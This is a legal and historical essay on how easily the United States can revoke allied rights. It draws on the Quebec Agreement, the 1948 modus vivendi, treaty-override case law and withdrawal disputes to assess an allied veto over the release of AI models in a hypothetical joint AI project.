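President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943, after months of British complaints that the Americans were withholding information about the atomic bomb project. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". They also agreed that neither country would share information about the project with another country unless both consented. In return, Churchill let the President decide what commercial benefits Britain would get from atomic energy after the war.

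The two leaders also set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. The committee agreed on the programme of work and allocated scarce materials. But it remained "subject to the control of the respective Governments", so it could not bind a President who disagreed.

The 1944 agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill was a sole executive agreement. Roosevelt made it without the Senate, and Congress did not learn of it until 1947, according to *The Bomb and the Special Relationship* (Kimball, 2007). It had no end date and no withdrawal clause. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named for the project's British code name, the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

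According to the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945), Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told a meeting at the Pentagon on 4 July 1945 that the British government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. The consent procedure worked, but this was not much of a test. Kimball writes that Churchill had casually initialled a note telling British officials to go along with whatever the Americans decided.

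### How Britain lost its rights

Britain lost access to American atomic information before it lost the veto. In November 1945, President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. When Britain later asked for help building plutonium reactors, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science.

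Efforts to replace the Quebec Agreement also failed. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department history, traces part of the difficulty to Article 102 of the United Nations Charter. The American negotiators thought they might have to register a new agreement with the United Nations, which would make it public during talks on international control of the bomb. No American statute yet prevented the sharing, so the failure was political, and the vague wording of the memorandum made it easier for the efforts to fail.

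The obstacle became a legal one in August 1946, when the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* barred the United States from exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that enforceable international safeguards existed. Anyone who disclosed restricted data to give a foreign country an advantage faced up to 20 years in prison. An international agreement overrode the act only if the Senate or Congress approved the agreement after the act became law. The Quebec Agreement was older and had neither kind of approval, so officials could not use it to justify breaking the act.

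Belgium, which supplied uranium from the Congo, had the same problem when it wanted to send scientists to the United States to study industrial uses of atomic energy. In early 1947 the State Department told the American ambassador that the 1946 act made such exchanges unlawful (*The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Belgium*, 1947). That May, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson accepted that the United States had obligations to Belgium under its uranium agreement, but he maintained in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Belgium* (Acheson 1947) that research had not reached the stage at which those obligations would apply.

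Britain's veto ended because senators objected to it, not because of the 1946 act. The act let the President supply atomic weapons to the armed forces for whatever use he thought national defence required, and nothing in it stopped Truman from asking Britain first. Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, who both sat on the joint congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy, pressed the administration to get rid of the consent clause. According to the *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*, they had known about the clause for some time when they discussed it with officials.

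The senators had leverage because Congress was about to debate the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe. In *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*, Robert Lovett (1947) urged quick talks with Britain and Canada to keep atomic issues out of that debate. At a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee (1947) that December, a British member asked what would happen to the wartime agreements. Lovett wanted most of them ended and suggested recording the outcome informally, in an agreed minute of the committee.

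The result was the modus vivendi, or temporary working arrangement, of 7 January 1948. Under a clause quoted in the National Security Council's *Staff Study* (1952), the three governments would regard all their atomic agreements as "null and of no effect", with some exceptions that did not include the veto.

Two weeks later Lovett explained to the joint committee why the Senate did not need to vote. He said State Department lawyers regarded the document as an informal, interim arrangement of a kind that "has not been considered to require Senatorial confirmation" (Lovett, 1948, *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*). The conclusion was reasonable, because a President had made the promise alone and Britain had now agreed to end it. Because Britain had agreed, it also had no claim for breach of the Quebec Agreement's consent clause.

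Britain briefly received a weaker promise during the Korean War. On 7 December 1950 Truman told Prime Minister Clement Attlee that he would not consider using the atomic bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, and Truman refused. By the next day American officials had replaced the promise with a public statement that Truman wished to keep Attlee informed.

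According to the 1950 *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* and an attached note, the Americans then argued that Britain should delete the original promise from its minutes. Britain removed it from the copy it gave them but kept it in its own files. An ally that accepts an oral promise from a President may later be unable to prove that the President made it.

Britain got better terms after Congress relaxed the law in 1954. The *Agreement for Co-operation regarding Atomic Information for Mutual Defence Purposes* (FCDO, 1955) provided that information-sharing would continue until both governments agreed to end it. The agreement could take effect only after each government confirmed that it had met its own legal requirements, so American officials could keep the promise without breaking a statute.

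### Later statutes override earlier agreements

Congress used its power to override treaties as early as 1798. When war with France seemed likely, it passed an act declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the United States. In the *Head Money Cases* (1884), shipping companies challenged a federal tax on each immigrant they brought to the country. The Supreme Court held that the tax was valid even if it violated earlier treaties, confirming that a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty.

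The rule can be harsh. Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer living in California, left for a visit to China in 1887 with an official certificate entitling him to return. Congress cancelled all such certificates while he was sailing back. In 1889 the Supreme Court accepted that the new law contradicted American treaties with China but upheld his exclusion.

A later Congress could override an allied veto over model releases just as easily. If the Senate approved the veto as part of a treaty in 2027 and Congress passed a law in 2031 ordering the Energy Department to release a particular model, the department would have to release it.

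Courts give treaties some protection against accidental repeal. In 1987 Congress made it unlawful for the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) to keep an office in the United States. The following year a federal court refused to apply the law to the PLO's mission to the United Nations in New York, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to break the UN headquarters agreement. Congress could end an allied veto with a law that mentioned it, but a general law telling agencies to publish their AI models faster would probably leave the veto in place.

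### Can Congress promise not to change the law?

An ally might ask Congress to promise not to repeal the ally's veto without the ally's consent. Guam, an American island territory in the Pacific, wanted a similar promise in the 1990s. A bill then before Congress would have required both the federal government and Guam to agree to any amendment of the act defining Guam's new status. It would also have required Guam's consent before later federal laws could apply on the island.

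OLC concluded in the Department of Justice's *Mutual Consent Provisions in the Proposed Guam Commonwealth Act* (1994) that neither promise was enforceable. Part of its reasoning was that Congress may let a territory govern itself but must keep the power to change or end the arrangement. That part applies only to territories, so it has no bearing on Britain or Japan.

In the rest of the opinion, which is more relevant, OLC relied on the principle that one Congress cannot prevent the next from amending or repealing its laws. Without that principle, a temporary majority could give its policies almost the force of a constitution.

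OLC recognised an exception for property. If the government sells land or issues a bond, a later Congress cannot simply take back what the buyer acquired. But OLC did not consider a veto over legislation to be property, because a government cannot sign away its sovereign powers by contract. It cited a 1986 case in which California public bodies had joined the Social Security system under an agreement that let them leave. Congress later removed that right, and the Supreme Court held that Congress had not taken anyone's property.

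OLC also argued that Guam's government was not a "person" protected by the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause. Allied governments would face the same argument. In 2002, in a case two Americans brought against Libya, the D.C. Circuit held that foreign states are not "persons" under that clause.

This reasoning does not make an allied veto over model releases unlawful. OLC mentioned *Currin v. Wallace*, the tobacco case, as possible support for such consent requirements. But Congress could not require a later Congress to get the allies' consent before repealing the veto.

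The Guam opinion has weaknesses as a guide. The Justice Department had changed its view several times, from doubt in 1959 to acceptance in 1963 and rejection in the early 1990s. It also promised to honour its existing commitments, including a mutual-consent clause in the agreement that made the Northern Mariana Islands a US commonwealth. An ally could also argue that foreign states have rights under international law that a territory lacks. This is a good argument for keeping the promise, but it would probably not persuade an American court to strike down a repeal.

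The Department of Justice also thought it dishonest to put an unenforceable promise in a statute without making clear that it was unenforceable. By that standard, an AI act should not describe the allies' rights as permanent.

### Can the President leave an agreement alone?

The Constitution sets out how the United States makes a treaty but not how it leaves one. In the nineteenth century, Congress or the Senate usually took part in the decision to leave, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). Presidents began ending treaties without them in 1899, and this became normal over the twentieth century.

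*Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) is the only case on the subject to reach the Supreme Court. After President Jimmy Carter decided to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued. The Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether Carter had the power to end the treaty. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts should not answer. Justice Lewis Powell thought it was too early to decide, because Congress had taken no formal action against Carter. If it had, Powell wrote, the Court would have had a duty to resolve the dispute.

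Congress came closer to that kind of confrontation in 2019, when it required 120 days' notice before the President could begin leaving the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over member countries. President Donald Trump gave the other members notice in 2020 without waiting the 120 days. OLC defended this by claiming that only the President has the power to leave treaties and that Congress cannot restrict it. The Congressional Research Service found no earlier public claim by the executive branch that went so far.

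In 2023 Congress took the opposite position in section 1250A of its annual defence act. The President may not suspend or end American membership of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding treaty, without the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting or an act of Congress. The section also bars spending on an unapproved withdrawal and requires 180 days' notice to Congress. OLC had not withdrawn its 2020 opinion by February 2026, and no court has decided which branch is right.

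Defenders of the President compare leaving a treaty to dismissing an official. The Senate must approve both treaties and senior appointments, yet Presidents can dismiss many officials without its consent. *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthened the President's removal power, which makes the comparison more attractive. Supporters of Congress reply that the Constitution makes treaties, like statutes, part of the supreme law of the land, and that a President cannot repeal a statute.

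Congress has the better argument when it has expressly forbidden withdrawal. Presidents have long withdrawn from treaties on their own, but almost always when no statute prohibited it. Under *Youngstown*, a President who defied section 1250A would need an exclusive constitutional power to withdraw, and the claim to such a power has little history behind it because it was first made in 2020. But an ally cannot count on a ruling, since a court might again decline to hear the case.

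The NATO law would not cover an AI agreement, so Congress would have to write a similar rule for the project, even if it had approved the agreement by ordinary statute. The United States joined the World Health Organization in 1948 under a joint resolution of Congress, but Trump gave notice of withdrawal in January 2025 without asking Congress to vote again.

A President's withdrawal from the agreement would not repeal the statutes that Congress had passed to carry it out. If one of those statutes barred the Energy Department from releasing a model without allied consent, the department would still need that consent. The statute should name the countries whose consent is required, because if it referred only to "members of the project", officials could argue after a withdrawal that the project no longer had members.

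A notice period would also help. NATO members must give a year's notice before leaving, and an AI agreement could require the same. It could let allies use that year to collect copies of models they had helped pay for, subject to any export and secrecy rules that still applied.

### Could an ally sue in an American court?

In 1999, Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the state had not told of his right to contact the German consulate. The International Court of Justice ordered a delay, and Germany asked the US Supreme Court to enforce the order. The Supreme Court refused, noting that Germany had filed very late and that the United States did not appear to have waived its immunity from suit. Arizona executed LaGrand that day. In 2001, the International Court ruled that the United States had violated its obligations to Germany.

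An ally that sued over a broken promise about AI would face similar obstacles. It would need standing, which means showing a specific injury that the US government caused and a court could remedy. An ally that had lost a promised vote could probably show this more easily than an ordinary citizen could. But it would also need a waiver of the US government's immunity and a right that American courts could enforce, which a treaty that is not self-executing would not provide.

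An ally's case would be stronger if Congress had put the right in a statute. In 2012, at an earlier stage of the passport dispute in *Zivotofsky*, the Supreme Court held that courts could decide whether a President must obey a statute on foreign affairs. A claim under a statute is therefore harder to dismiss as a political question. In the AI act, Congress could allow allied governments to sue the Secretary of Energy and specify which court would hear the case and whether it could stop a release while it decided.

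Congress could also prepare to defend its role in court. An early version of the NATO law that passed the Senate included a procedure for authorising a lawsuit on behalf of either house, but the final act omitted it. The Congressional Research Service thinks a suit authorised by a whole chamber would have a better chance than one brought by individual members. Private companies might also have standing. For example, an American chipmaker might sue if it lost access to a simpler export procedure because the United States left the project.

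None of these suits would help once Congress had repealed the veto.

### Contracts and damages

A contract can still bind the government after the law changes, although the remedy for a breach is usually money. The leading case, *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), arose from a banking crisis in the 1980s. Federal regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy savings institutions that took over failing ones. Congress ended that treatment in 1989, and three institutions sued. The Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. Under the main opinion, the contracts left Congress free to change the law but made the government responsible for the resulting losses.

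The government would have two main defences in an AI case. The first is that courts do not treat a contract as giving up sovereign power unless it does so unmistakably. This defence would be much weaker against a contract that only made the United States pay for the effects of new laws. The second is that the government does not usually owe damages when a general law happens to prevent it from performing a contract. This defence would be weak if Congress had passed an act aimed at the AI project itself.

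The rule in *Winstar* would protect commercial promises much better than political ones. Suppose a Japanese company paid $3 billion in advance for five equal years of computing time in a federal data centre, and Congress ended the service after two years. The company could seek the $1.8 billion it had paid for the unused years and perhaps other losses. The Treasury has a permanent appropriation for most court judgments, so Congress would not normally need to vote on the payment. But if Congress also took away Japan's vote on the project's board, the court would not restore it.

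The ally should keep such a contract separate from the treaty. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large contract claims against the government, has no jurisdiction over claims that depend on a treaty unless Congress provides otherwise. The contract may also be safer if a company holds it instead of the allied government. In 1931 the Supreme Court held that a Russian company could claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment after the United States had taken over its shipbuilding contracts.

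Shared inventions can also become ordinary property. The wartime partners had treated rights in inventions connected with the Combined Policy Committee as held in trust. They ended the trust in an agreement published by the FCDO (1956), which gave the rights in any patented invention to the government that employed the inventor. An AI agreement could similarly give Britain ownership of a testing method its engineers had developed, which it would keep after the project ended.

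### International claims

An ally could take its complaint to an international court or arbitration panel only if the United States had agreed to that forum. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it. In 2005 it left the protocol that had let Mexico bring the consular case at issue in *Medellín*.

An AI agreement could include its own arbitration clause covering anything that happened before a withdrawal took effect. If the United States ignored an award, the allies would have trouble enforcing it in American courts. They could still respond under international law by suspending some of their own obligations. The Netherlands, for example, might stop supplying chipmaking machines it had promised to the project. This could put more pressure on Washington than a judgment would, although it might also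 harm the whole project.

### Safeguards on allied territory

Britain kept some control over American nuclear operations after it lost its veto over the bomb, because American aircraft used British bases. It could refuse the use of those bases, though it could not stop an attack launched from the United States. In January 1952 the two governments announced that any emergency use of the bases "would be a matter for joint decision". The National Security Council study later that year recognised that the United States needed some countries' consent before launching atomic strikes from their territory.

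An ally that hosted part of the AI project would be in a similar position. Congress cannot repeal British law, so a British court could go on protecting a data centre in Britain after the United States left the project. If Britain also held usable model weights, it could keep running the models. The kill switches in MacAskill's plan would be most secure in data centres outside the United States, where American officials could not lawfully remove them without the host country's consent.

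The US government could still apply pressure by refusing licences for replacement chips, ordering American engineers home or stopping updates. The British copy of the model would then gradually fall behind.

An ally can give up a physical advantage, as Britain did with its uranium. When the talks on the modus vivendi began, Britain had stockpiled about 3,200 tons, which the American bomb programme badly needed. According to Lovett, the British negotiators arrived with instructions not to ship "a single pound" of it. They went home to consult during the talks and returned ready to give up most of it. The United States also got all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years. In return, Britain got technical information in nine areas, but only as far as American law allowed. An ally that depended on the United States for defence and money might likewise agree to close a data centre, even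 if no American official had the right to close it.

### Which rights are hardest to take back?

The table ranks the main ways to protect an allied right, from the easiest for the United States to undo to the hardest.

| Basis of the right | Who can end it | What the ally can do then |
|---|---|---|
| Political promise, oral or written | The President, at any time | Protest |
| Sole executive agreement | The President, or Congress by statute | Bring an international claim if the United States broke the agreement and had accepted a tribunal |
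| Treaty or congressional-executive agreement | Congress by statute, and probably the President after any notice period | Bring the same kind of claim, and use any exit rights in the agreement |
| The same agreement, with a statute against withdrawal | Congress by statute; the President only if OLC's 2020 opinion is correct | Ask a court to enforce the statute, if Congress gave allies the right to sue |
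| Veto written into a statute | Congress by a new statute | Sue an agency that ignores the veto before repeal, if the statute allows it |
| Commercial contract | Congress can stop performance, usually at a price | Claim damages |
| Equipment and usable weights on allied soil | The ally, though the United States can apply pressure | Keep using them |

A statutory veto is much safer than a presidential promise while the parties are divided, because repealing it would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. But Congress could put the repeal in a spending bill that it had to pass to keep the government open, and opponents might accept the repeal rather than block the whole bill.
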